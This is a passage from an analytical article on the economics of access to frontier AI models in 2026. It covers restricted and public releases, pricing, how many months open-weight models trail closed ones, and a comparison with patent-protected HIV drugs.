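|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Selected customers | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Everyone | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Vetted partners | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Everyone | $50 |
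| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Everyone | $40 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | Everyone, including to download | $4 |

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) shows that Mythos 5.1 cost the same as the public Fable 5.1. The barrier to using Mythos 5.1 was therefore Anthropic's permission, which cheaper computing cannot remove. Lacking that permission made little difference to most users. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, but Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

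### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the gap between open and closed models shows roughly how long a company can keep an ability to itself. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and a separate analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*

| What the test measures | Months behind the best closed model |
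|---|---|
| Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. The four-month gap in the table equals 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

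Restrictions on dangerous abilities may therefore work only for a limited time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

However, Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models. Open-weight models also need chips, so they do little to relieve a shortage of computing power.

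### The comparison with patented drugs

A company with the only good model could charge far more than its unit cost, as HIV drug makers did before generic competition. Margins on AI are much smaller at present. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's revenue is gross profit, which would make the price about twice the unit cost, whereas American HIV drugs cost about 30 times as much as generic ones.

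A seller's profit margin matters less when costs fall quickly. If the price of a given level of AI keeps falling 5- to 13-fold a year, a price of twice the unit cost delays a buyer by a few months, and a price of 30 times the unit cost by 1.3 to 2.1 years. This assumes the seller passes on its savings, which a company without rivals might not do.

A drug patent can stop anyone else from selling the drug for about 20 years, but it makes the invention public. An AI company can keep its model secret for as long as it likes and sell only the answers, but it can't stop a rival from training another model with the same abilities. That rival may have to spend billions of dollars on chips, whereas a generic drug maker could copy a pill fairly cheaply. Rivals can save money by training on a leading model's answers, which some of Fable 5's safeguards aim to prevent.

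Waiting also has different consequences for patients and AI users. An HIV drug works as well for a patient in Malawi whether or not someone in America has a newer one. But a bank defending itself against hackers, or a company competing with a better-equipped rival, can lose because its AI is eight months behind. Restricted access therefore supports a forecast of lasting *relative* scarcity, in which most people would get each level of AI within about a year but never have the best available. The delay could grow much longer if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models or governments banned them, because high prices would then attract too few competitors to bring prices down.
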